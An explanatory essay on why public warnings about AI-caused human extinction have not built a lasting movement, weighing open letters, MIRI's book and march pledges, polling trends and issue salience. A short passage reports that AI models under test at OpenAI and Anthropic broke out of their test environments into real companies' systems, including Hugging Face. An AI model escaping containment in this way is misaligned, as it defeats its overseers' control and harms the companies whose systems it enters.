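# Why warnings of human extinction have not built a lasting public movement on AI governance

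## What does the claim say, and what would count as mobilisation?

Existential risk from AI is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Most accounts of it involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform all humans at most mental tasks. Engineers train modern AI systems on data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a system with goals that nobody chose. If such a system were also far more capable than the people overseeing it, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Researchers call this loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about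 how likely that is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given what would be lost.

### Four public warnings

The risk of human extinction from AI became front-page news in 2023, after specialists had argued about it for years, mostly among themselves. On 22 March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Extinction was only part of the case. The letter also asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and whether people should "automate away all the jobs", as well as whether to develop nonhuman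 minds that might replace humanity. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but Silicon Valley did not heed it, as Semafor noted in *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three companies building the technology, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said that experts found it hard to voice such concerns and that the organisers wanted to "open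 up discussion". They proposed no law and suggested nothing for ordinary readers to do.

The bluntest version of the claim appeared on 16 September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied advanced AI for more than two decades. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, every person on Earth will die, and they add that they do not mean this as hyperbole. A primary goal, according to MIRI's release-day announcement (2025), was to get everyone talking about the situation, "not just policymakers and technical folks". The publisher's blurb calls the book an instant New York Times bestseller. MIRI asks readers to contact their political representatives and to pledge to march in Washington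 for an international treaty banning superintelligence.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. The unusual mix of signatories itself made news. *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide. Soon after the launch, the Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, and the institute's tally later reached 134,015.

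These four texts differ more than people tend to assume. If an existential-risk message is one whose main point is that AI could end humanity, the one-sentence statement and the book qualify. The pause letter mixes that message with others. The 2025 statement, which has the most signatures, does not mention extinction. The institute's announcement of it, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), puts "even the possibility of human extinction" at the end of a list of worries that starts with economic displacement.

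### The claim of November 2025

Eighteen days after that statement, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that communication strategies centred on existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization". They also concluded that trying to build a popular movement specifically around catastrophic risk is likely to be difficult, "or even counterproductive".

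Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala, Jai Bhambra and Rowan Emslie wrote the paper, a joint product of two non-profits and an agency. Emslie runs communications at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels policy organisation that calls itself a "think-and-do tank". The centre names the Seismic Foundation and Blue State as its partners. Seismic is a non-profit that supplies marketing expertise to the cause of responsible AI, and its profile on the jobs site Idealist includes the line "Awareness is one thing, raising cultural salience is another." Blue State is a strategy and creative agency that grew out of digital work on political campaigns.

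This background affects how much weight to give the verdict. People who work in communications tend to look for both the problem and the solution in the message, and much of the paper's survey evidence comes from Seismic's own earlier report. However, the paper does not dismiss the danger. It also supports rules that would reduce catastrophic risk, but argues that warning the public about extinction is a poor way to get them.

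They begin by arguing that policy in democracies depends on salience as well as on lobbying and the preferences of elites. Salience means how high an issue ranks among the problems people name or act on without being prompted. When an industry is lobbying hard against action, a politician has little reason to act on a worry that doesn't affect how people vote. Many people say they worry about AI when surveyed, but AI ranks low among the public's priorities.

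Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages do nothing to close that gap. They cite psychological reasons why people avoid the subject, flat search data, and a message test in which existential risk came last of six themes. They therefore recommend that campaigns start from near-term harms, meaning damage that people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or chatbots that harm children.

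The last step is meant to bring the extinction problem back in. Suppose public anger over suicides linked to chatbots leads legislators to require safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors could use the same powers on a system that threatened far more people. The paper's model is environmental policy, where separate fights over air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one durable agenda. It offers this comparison as a heuristic, not a prediction. The paper also concedes that the plan could fail if legislators stopped at age limits for chatbots, or if the industry succeeded in portraying the whole campaign as a moral panic.

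The argument has three parts: a historical claim (there has been no sustained mobilisation), a causal claim (the extinction message is to blame) and a piece of advice (begin with jobs and children). One part can be right when another is wrong. A movement might have failed to appear because nobody organised it, or because two and a half years is a short time to build one. In either case, the historical claim would be true but the extinction message would not be to blame. The authors acknowledge that they infer the psychological part from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

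### From awareness to action

Campaigners and their critics both like to quote polls, signature counts and march attendance as if they all measured one thing, public backing. They measure at least five:

1. Awareness: having heard that AI might end humanity.
2. Concern: the worry people report when a survey asks them about that danger.
3. Support for regulation: agreeing, again when asked, that governments should restrict the technology.
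4. Salience: ranking the issue high among the country's problems without a prompt.
5. Action: protesting, joining, donating, petitioning or voting on the issue. When people do this together to press for a policy, it is mobilisation.

A hypothetical school bus driver in Ohio has heard the warning in an interview with Hinton. When a pollster asks whether AI threatens humanity's future, she says yes, like 61% of Americans in a poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023. Asked about the rules, she picks robust regulation, as did 73% in the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement. A week later, another pollster asks her to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, and she says grocery prices. She hasn't joined a group or written to anyone, and she will vote based on schools and taxes.

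A campaigner can truthfully count her as aware, concerned and in favour of regulation, but her senator can safely ignore her. Her answers are consistent, since agreeing with a pollster commits her to nothing and she didn't have to weigh AI against grocery prices in either poll.

People also do not have to pass through the five in order. A few hundred committed people can march while the rest of the public ranks AI low among its concerns, and an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator may join a protest without ever having thought about extinction.

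### What "sustained" would require

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that surveys repeated over time and records of donations and membership would have served them better than search data. Those sources are a good starting point for four tests.

The obvious measure of mobilisation is the number of people involved, although no figure marks the point where a campaign becomes a movement. MIRI's march provides a usable benchmark, because people who believe the warning chose it. On the book's website, *March to Stop Superintelligence* promises a march only if 100,000 people pledge to attend, on the grounds that large marches are powerful and small ones can send the wrong message. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, the page's designer also doubted that small protests achieve anything.

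A 2026 copy of the pledge page showed 1,056 pledges and 1,896 people signed up for notifications. The Statement on Superintelligence had 134,015 signatures, about 127 for every pledge. The comparison is a bit unfair, since anyone in the world can sign a statement in a minute while a march in Washington means travel, and far fewer people may have seen the pledge page. But the pledge commits nobody until 100,000 people have joined, which removes one of the better reasons for staying at home, the fear that no one else will come. Even so, the count was only about 1% of the target.

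Repetition matters as much as size, so one big turnout after a shocking news story would not be enough. Evidence of sustained mobilisation would be a series of events over several months, in more than one city, with steady or growing attendance. Open letters do not count, however many there are, because a few organisations can publish one every year, with many of the same famous signatories, without anyone else doing anything.

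Advocacy on AI can be well funded without having many members. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Future of Life Institute had paid for 30 projects to produce AI safety content since launching a digital media programme the year before, and that it planned to spend $100,000 a month. That spending buys an audience but is no evidence that the audience has organised, because an institute with rich donors could keep it up for decades without any members. Small donations, dues, local chapters and volunteers who are still active a year later would be much better evidence.

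The remaining test is whether politicians have to respond, which requires a demand specific enough to refuse. Any politician can agree that extinction should be "a global priority" without doing anything about it, but that is harder with a call for a treaty or a prohibition. The response might be a bill, a hearing, a recorded vote or a candidate having to take a position in a debate. A refusal counts too, since many real movements lose. There should also be some sign that pressure from constituents produced the response, because legislators listen to expert briefings as well, and a bill that resulted from a briefing is weak evidence of public mobilisation.

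A campaign can show some mobilisation without scoring well on all four measures. But if it fails on every one, the historical part of the claim holds.

### A claim with a date on it

When Trippenbach and colleagues published on 9 November 2025, the book had been out for less than eight weeks and the Statement on Superintelligence for less than three. It was too early to know whether either would lead to anything sustained, so the verdict rests on the warnings of 2023 and what followed them.

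The events of 2026 are a fairer trial. On 11 July, protesters walked across San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters. They wanted the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing development of frontier models, the most advanced ones, if all the other major labs credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, writes that he would have stayed away from a march about AI being bad in general, and that the elegance of this one demand brought him out. He is one marcher, but his reason concerns the proposed remedy, which a comparison of frightening themes cannot measure. The demand was aimed at company heads, so it would pass the test about politicians only indirectly. In September, half the voters in a poll reported by Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, thought AI was moving too fast, a concern the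 bus driver would have shared.

Growth in protest would not by itself refute the claim, because it also matters who protests and why. Trippenbach and colleagues expect near-term harms to bring people out, so a protest about jobs would fit their advice, while one about extinction would count against it. Many protests will be hard to classify. The safety groups have found allies in labour unions and a conservative think tank, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that these new partners do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

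## How many people fear that AI could end humanity, and is the number growing?

About 45% of Americans say they are concerned that AI will end the human race. The share was about the same in April 2023 and April 2026, with a dip in between. Several polls from September 2026 found higher shares, up to 73%, but they asked different questions, so they can't show how much the fear has grown. The clearest change since 2023 is that liberals have become much more worried, while conservatives' level of concern has stayed the same.

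### The same question since 2023

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable figures on attitudes to AI over several years are rare, because most surveys capture a single moment. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, a British polling firm, which asks Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The table combines people who are very concerned and somewhat concerned. Its last column shows which of the four big public warnings of 2023 and 2025 had come out since the previous poll.

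| Fieldwork | Concerned | New warnings |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | Pause letter (March 2023) |
| November 2023 | 43% | One-sentence extinction statement (May 2023) |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | None of the four |
| March 2025 | 37% | None of the four |
| June 2025 | 43% | None of the four |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) |

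The first poll surveyed 20,810 adults, and YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 for the November figure. Later samples were smaller: 1,110 people at the end of 2024 (according to the trade site MarketingProfs), 1,112 for YouGov (2025) in June, and 1,099 for YouGov (2026) in the spring. At that size, a result can be off by about four points. Because both polls in a comparison have this error, their results must differ by nearly six points before chance is an unlikely explanation. By that standard, the fall to 36% and the climb back to 45% are both real, but the step from 43% to 45% could easily be chance.

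The share of people who are *very* concerned has hardly changed. It was 19% in April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026. If movements draw on people who feel strongly, the pool of likely recruits did not grow in those three years, though 18% of American adults is still more than 40 million people.

Opinion shifted more at the unconcerned end of the scale. The share of Americans who were not very concerned or not concerned at all fell from 47% in November 2023 to 38% in April 2026, while the share who were not sure rose from 11% to 18%. Differences in how the two surveys were run may explain some of this, but the results do suggest that people have become less confident that the danger is nothing to worry about, without necessarily becoming afraid.

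The timing of changes in public concern gives little support to the idea that warnings alone move the public. The pause letter came out before the first poll, so nobody knows whether it raised concern. The extinction statement came out between two polls that show a small drop, and concern kept falling for another year. Concern then rose six points in the spring of 2025, when none of the four warnings had come out recently. The book and the Statement on Superintelligence both came out between June 2025 and April 2026, when concern rose two points. The polls could have missed a brief rise in concern after a warning, but a rise that brief wouldn't help build a movement.

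Americans seem to have soured on AI in general in the spring of 2025. YouGov found that between March and June, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% to 47%, and the share who were very concerned about deepfakes (fabricated video and audio) rose from 58% to 63%. Concern about dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity rose similarly. Concern about extinction also rose over this period. Answers to the extinction question may therefore partly reflect how people feel about AI that month, whatever they have heard about superintelligence.

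### How much depends on the wording

The 46% figure from April 2023 drew immediate criticism. Before the extinction question, respondents had answered one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned the pause letter's fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Those questions might have made them more pessimistic.

In response to the complaint, YouGov ran the question again a few days later with 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the item on machine intelligence and moved the pause question to the end. The new survey began by asking about human extinction from any cause, then listed AI among nine threats and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The result was again 46%. This is an unusually good check for a survey question, and it makes the figure hard to dismiss as a product of question order.

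More Americans were concerned about several other threats on the list of nine than about AI. Two thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about a world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI, which came just ahead of an act of God (42%). A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. One in ten were concerned about all nine threats, which suggests that some people express concern readily.

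Naming a cause also seems to increase the worry. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without giving a cause, 43% were concerned, three points fewer than when it named AI and far fewer than when it named nuclear weapons. This is illogical, because anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should fear the end of humanity at least as much. YouGov attributes it to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a vaguer one that includes it. So asking people about extinction from AI creates a little of the concern that the poll then reports.

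A harder problem is that the phrase "concerned about the possibility" is ambiguous, as a commenter pointed out on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement. Some people will answer according to how likely they think human extinction is, and others according to how terrible it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand and someone who expects to die of it can both honestly tick "very concerned", but they would probably respond quite differently to an invitation to a march.

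Asking about likelihood directly doesn't settle the matter. In the April 2023 poll 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, almost as many as were concerned. However, 62% said the same of an act of God, and only 51% thought that humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, so these answers are hard to treat as probabilities. Three years later Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a much lower figure. Of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. (The "don't care" in the title refers to how voters rank the issue.)

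At the other extreme, a poll can ask only whether AI "could" be a threat. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station report from August 2023, gave YouGov results in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. The 46% and the 43% came from the same pollster in the same year. To agree with the softer statement, a person only has to grant that a threat is conceivable.

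Polls from one country in roughly one period can therefore put the share of people who "fear extinction from AI" anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters. Campaigners can quote the top of that range to show that the public is already on board, and sceptics can quote the bottom. Comparing results from different pollsters, such as 46% from one in 2023 and 73% from another in 2026, can also mistakenly suggest a sharp rise.

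### The polls of September 2026

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It found 38% of Americans very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The words "could" and "potentially" make the question closer to the soft wording of August 2023 than to YouGov's regular wording, and the result is also close to the 2023 result. The polls also differ in how many people gave no opinion: only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer, whereas 18% of the people in YouGov's April poll were unsure. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's April figure from 45% to 54%, which closes about a third of the gap between the two polls without any change in opinion.

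Even so, the share who were "very concerned", 38%, is twice what YouGov found in April, and the softer wording may not explain the whole difference.

Two weeks earlier, on 13–15 September, the polling firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults a different question in an online poll for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The headline figure of about two thirds combines all three groups. Including "moderate" is debatable, since it is a natural choice for people with no firm view. Without it, the total is 37%.

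CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This includes harms far less serious than extinction, such as a model emptying somebody's bank account. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. This poll drew its sample at random from a panel meant to represent the whole population, while YouGov relies on people who have volunteered to take surveys, which is another reason not to mix their figures.

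People who fear for human survival often have a different danger in mind from the people issuing the warnings. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Respondents had to choose, so many of the 52% may fear both. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about machines that nobody can control, whoever owns them. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist or a dictator with a powerful AI could agree with everything in the 73% question and still see no need for a treaty against superintelligence, because keeping the technology away from such people would seem enough.

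### Support for rules and for a slower pace

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI well before September. In YouGov's spring poll, 75% wanted more regulation, including 48% who wanted much more, and 4% wanted less. Six months earlier, a similar share, 73%, had supported robust regulation in the poll that accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

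These majorities are much larger than the share of people who told YouGov they worry about extinction. Many Americans must therefore want rules for other reasons, and a campaign for regulation doesn't have to convince them that AI could end humanity. The polls support Trippenbach and colleagues on this point, at least if the campaign needs only agreement.

Support falls as proposals get stricter. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue for the sake of the benefits.

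It is unclear whether support for a pause has grown or fallen. In the first days of April 2023, 69% of Americans told YouGov they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, compared with 48% in the Politico poll. The two results are hard to compare because six months is a modest request and the Politico question set the pause against the benefits of continuing. Results can also differ between surveys that ask the same question. In a follow-up poll a few days later, YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three versions of its question. Support was 57% for a bare version, 61% for the original version, which cited the technology leaders who had signed the letter, and 60% for a version that also gave the critics' case. The wording made little difference, but support for the original version was eight points lower than in the first survey, which had different questions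 around it.

Polls also differ on how many people think AI is developing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought so, compared with half of voters in the other September poll, which Gold reported. Both figures show that many people hold this view, but it would be unwise to conclude more from either.

### Liberals moved, conservatives did not

YouGov's regular question does show one large rise, among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This is better evidence of a real rise than anything in the Quinnipiac or Politico polls, because YouGov asked the same question both times. If roughly a quarter of American adults are liberals, a 19-point rise among them would add about five points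 to the national figure, so the change could be hard to see in a total that also includes conservatives and moderates.

Other polls also find Democrats more worried than Republicans, though the size of the gap varies widely. In February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, in a question that did not name AI. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk from AI. The gap is wider on questions closer to current policy. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In a YouGov survey of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising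 quickly*, 2026).

Trump is the most likely reason for the split between liberals and conservatives. He has dismissed the warnings about extinction and argued against slowing down because China would gain an advantage, and voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they already support. Two thirds of Americans disapprove of how he is handling AI, so some liberals' worry about AI may also be worry about the government in charge of it. None of these polls tests that explanation. The split is still mild by American standards. Conservatives have not become less afraid since 2023, and 44% of Trump's voters would back a pause.

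Age also matters. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over, and the AP-NORC poll still found the young more worried than the old. Frequent users of AI tools were also more concerned than people who never used them, at 63% against 37% in the same 2023 poll.

### Warnings or incidents?

In the week of 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Fortune). Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers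 intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who heads another research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

The story spread quickly. Chivers (2026) covered it for Semafor in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. The AFP news agency's report, published in The New Indian Express as *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), included Hubinger's qualification that the risk from current models was low. By the middle of the month, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI.

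In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Yet about half the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. These results are compatible, because a person can think that Altman is frightened and still not trust him to do anything about it. An employee who resigns has less reason to promote the company's products, which may be why Coxon added that his post was "not a marketing stunt".

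The warnings may have increased public worry, but other AI news that summer could have contributed too. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after what it called "a series of warnings" that week, loosely connected the worry to the warnings. Over the summer, AI models under test at both OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken out of their test environments and into the systems of real companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Marks cited these break-ins in his own post as evidence for his claims. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow the automation of AI development.

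All the September polls came after both the incidents and the warnings, so their timing cannot show which of the two, if either, had an effect. Someone who became frightened that month might have been reacting to Hubinger's 10%, to the attack on Hugging Face, or to the way each made the other easier to believe. The rise among liberals was measured between 2023 and September 2026, so it could have happened at any point in those three years. On a broader question, the Quinnipiac poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, before the incidents and warnings.

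In 2023 and 2025 the public heard prominent warnings without a comparable run of incidents, and concern either fell or barely moved. This is evidence against the idea that warnings alone raise concern. If September 2026 was different, the incidents may well be the reason. Another possible reason is that these warnings came from people inside the companies, who gave numerical estimates of the danger. Neither would explain why conservatives stayed at 44%. They had access to the same news, so the effect of a warning probably also depends on who hears it and how politicians on their own side respond to it.

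YouGov could have roughly estimated what the warnings added by asking its usual question in August, after the break-ins and before Coxon resigned, and again a week after the resignation. The estimate would have been rough because the break-ins stayed in the news throughout September. To isolate the effect of the message itself, researchers have to choose at random who sees it, as they do in a survey experiment.

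## How high does AI rank among the things people want politicians to deal with?

AI ranks low. In four American polls between May and July 2026, only 1% or 2% of people chose it when they could name only one issue, though 45% had told YouGov that spring that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. But abortion and gun rights did no better in one of those polls, and they have two of the most durable movements in American politics, so a low rank can't explain on its own why warnings of extinction have not built a movement.

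### Why rank matters to politicians

A voter may want AI regulated but choose candidates for their positions on schools and taxes, so her senator can oppose new rules without losing her vote. But a company that would lose money under those rules will study them closely, hire lobbyists to fight them and remember which politicians helped. Organised interests therefore tend to have more say than the public on issues that few voters follow, even when polls strongly favour one side.

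Trippenbach and colleagues take this argument from political science. They expect the US technology lobby and the Trump administration to favour faster development over reducing risks unless the public mobilises on a large scale. They also argue that campaigns can change policy by raising an issue's salience, as with civil rights, climate and gun rights. They cite a tally of nearly 300 American interest groups that researchers credit with a measurable policy outcome since 1945.

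The theory has limits. A list of successful groups doesn't show how many others pushed an issue up the agenda and still lost. Cause and effect can also run the other way, because voters often start to care about an issue once politicians are fighting over it. And when few voters care about an issue, the advantage goes to whoever has access to decision-makers, usually industry but sometimes a few well-connected scientists.

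A national ranking is also only a rough guide to how people will vote. An issue that half the country ranks third might not change any votes, while AI could decide a close election if 2% of voters would switch parties over it.

In April 2026, Punchbowl News surveyed senior congressional staffers for *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters in the November midterm elections, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be. Democratic and Republican staffers gave almost the same answers about AI, so in April neither side expected it to decide many votes.

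### Four polls from the middle of 2026

In July 2026, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research institute, used an open-ended question to ask Americans which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% of registered voters named an economic issue, usually the cost of living. It lists only the answers that reached 4%, and AI is not among them.

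In the detailed results of Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026), 2% of all adults named "Tech/AI" as something they want politicians to deal with, compared with 27% who named the economy. Pew asked 1,793 people, so 2% is about 36 of them, and some of those may have been thinking of social media rather than AI.

Other pollsters gave respondents a list that included AI. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. The news outlet Puck published results from the same question a month later in its *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked likely voters in closely fought districts what Congress should make its top priority.

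| Poll | Type of question | AI | A leading issue in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | One priority, from a list | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest issue, from a list | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Puck, July | Biggest issue, from a list | 2% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Pew Research Center, July | One issue, no list | 2% (with other technology) | Economy, 27% |

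The polls agree closely, given how much their questions and samples differ. Letting people choose two issues raises AI's share only a little. In both June and July, 4% put AI first or second, while about 45% put the cost of living there.

Pew may have counted some worries about AI under other headings. Someone who fears that a chatbot will take their job might answer "jobs", for example. But only 1% of adults gave that answer, so it can't include many people who are worried about AI. The cost of living, at 14%, could include more if people blame data centres for their electricity bills.

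Pollsters have only recently started to treat AI as a separate issue. Navigator left it off the list in four earlier surveys, starting in February 2025. When Pew asked voters a similar open question in June 2018, its published categories had no heading for technology. Two per cent is low, but it is probably more than AI would have got a few years ago.

### How the type of question changes the answer

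Pew split its July sample in two, which makes the effect of offering a list of answers unusually easy to see. One half answered in their own words, and the other half, 1,761 people, chose from the economy, immigration, foreign policy, healthcare and education, or typed in something else.

| Issue | Own words | From the list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
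| Education | 1% | 5% |
| AI | 2% | Not on the list |
| No answer or not sure | 27% | 2% |

Healthcare's share was nearly five times as high with the list. Many people evidently care about healthcare but don't think of it first, and a list reminds them. It also gives an answer to the quarter of people who otherwise have none. AI was not on the list, so anyone who wanted candidates to discuss it had to type it in. AI still got 1% when Echelon and Navigator included it on their lists, so leaving it off probably didn't lower its share much.

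An open question is the best test of salience in the strict sense, because it measures which issues people think of without prompting. A list question shows which issues they choose after being reminded of the alternatives, and the result depends heavily on what is listed. Both types make people choose between issues, but a rating question has them judge each issue separately, so they can call all of them important.

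Rating questions make almost everything look urgent. In the October survey reported in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), majorities of voters called each of six issues very important to their vote, from the economy (84%) down to foreign policy (57%). *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation* (Shepard, 2026) reports that a growing share called the budget deficit a very big problem for the country in Pew's April survey of 5,103 adults. In July, though, 1% named the budget and the deficit as the issue they wanted to hear about.

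AI gets the same boost. In the July survey, 49% of adults were very concerned about its role in the economy, according to Daniller and colleagues. That was below the shares for petrol prices (56%) and electricity prices (54%), but above the 44% for people being unable to find work. An advocate could accurately cite this survey to say that AI worries more Americans than unemployment does, and a lobbyist could cite it to call AI a 2% issue.

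The gap between concern and priority also appears on everyday issues such as housing. In July, 64% of adults were very concerned about the cost of housing, which most people pay every month. Yet in Navigator's May poll, only 1% of likely voters chose housing as the top priority for Congress, the same share as chose AI. The samples differ, and some voters worried about rent presumably chose a broader economic issue instead. Still, the housing figures suggest that AI's low ranking need not have anything to do with how people react to talk of extinction.

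### Other causes with low ranks

In Puck's July poll, 4% of voters put AI first or second, compared with 2% each for abortion and gun rights. In Pew's open-ended question, AI tied with crime and came ahead of education and the environment, which got 1% each.

Environmental policy is an awkward example for Trippenbach and colleagues, who use it as their model of a durable agenda. Pew's July results include seven telephone polls from 1998 to 2018 that asked registered voters much the same open question. In each poll, only 2% to 4% named the environment as the issue they most wanted to hear about, although there was plenty of environmental campaigning in those two decades, backed by large membership organisations.

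A movement needs enough people who put its cause first, and a way to find them, but they don't have to be a majority. The two per cent of American adults who name AI as a top issue amount to about five million people. Only about a thousand people had pledged to join MIRI's march. Many of the five million will never have heard of the march, and their answers don't show what they want done about AI. Some may object to a data centre near them, and a few probably want the government to build more. Even so, a shortage of people who consider AI a top issue can't explain why so few pledged.

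An issue can also quickly become more important to voters. In August 2006, fewer than 1% of voters named guns in Pew's open question. In June 2018, four months after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, 8% did. Such concern can fade, but while it lasts, organisers have far more people than usual looking for something to join.

### Neither party owns the issue

Voters are also more likely to know which party to support on abortion and gun rights than on AI. Pew's July survey asked adults which party they agreed with on 12 areas of policy. On AI, 23% chose the Republicans, 22% the Democrats and 51% neither. The next-highest share choosing neither party was 33%, on the budget deficit. On immigration, it was only 21%.

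The 51% who chose "neither" probably include people who disliked both parties' positions on AI and people who didn't know what those positions were, since the question had no option for people who were unsure. Even among those who picked a side, few felt strongly: 9% strongly agreed with the Republicans and 8% with the Democrats.

A voter who is frightened of AI has no obvious way to vote on it. Someone who cares about abortion can express that by choosing a party, and the parties remind her of the issue at every election. A voter worried about superintelligence would have to research individual candidates, many of whom may never have mentioned it. This could keep AI low in the rankings even if every warning were persuasive. AI could rise quickly if one party decided that it could win over half the electorate on the issue.

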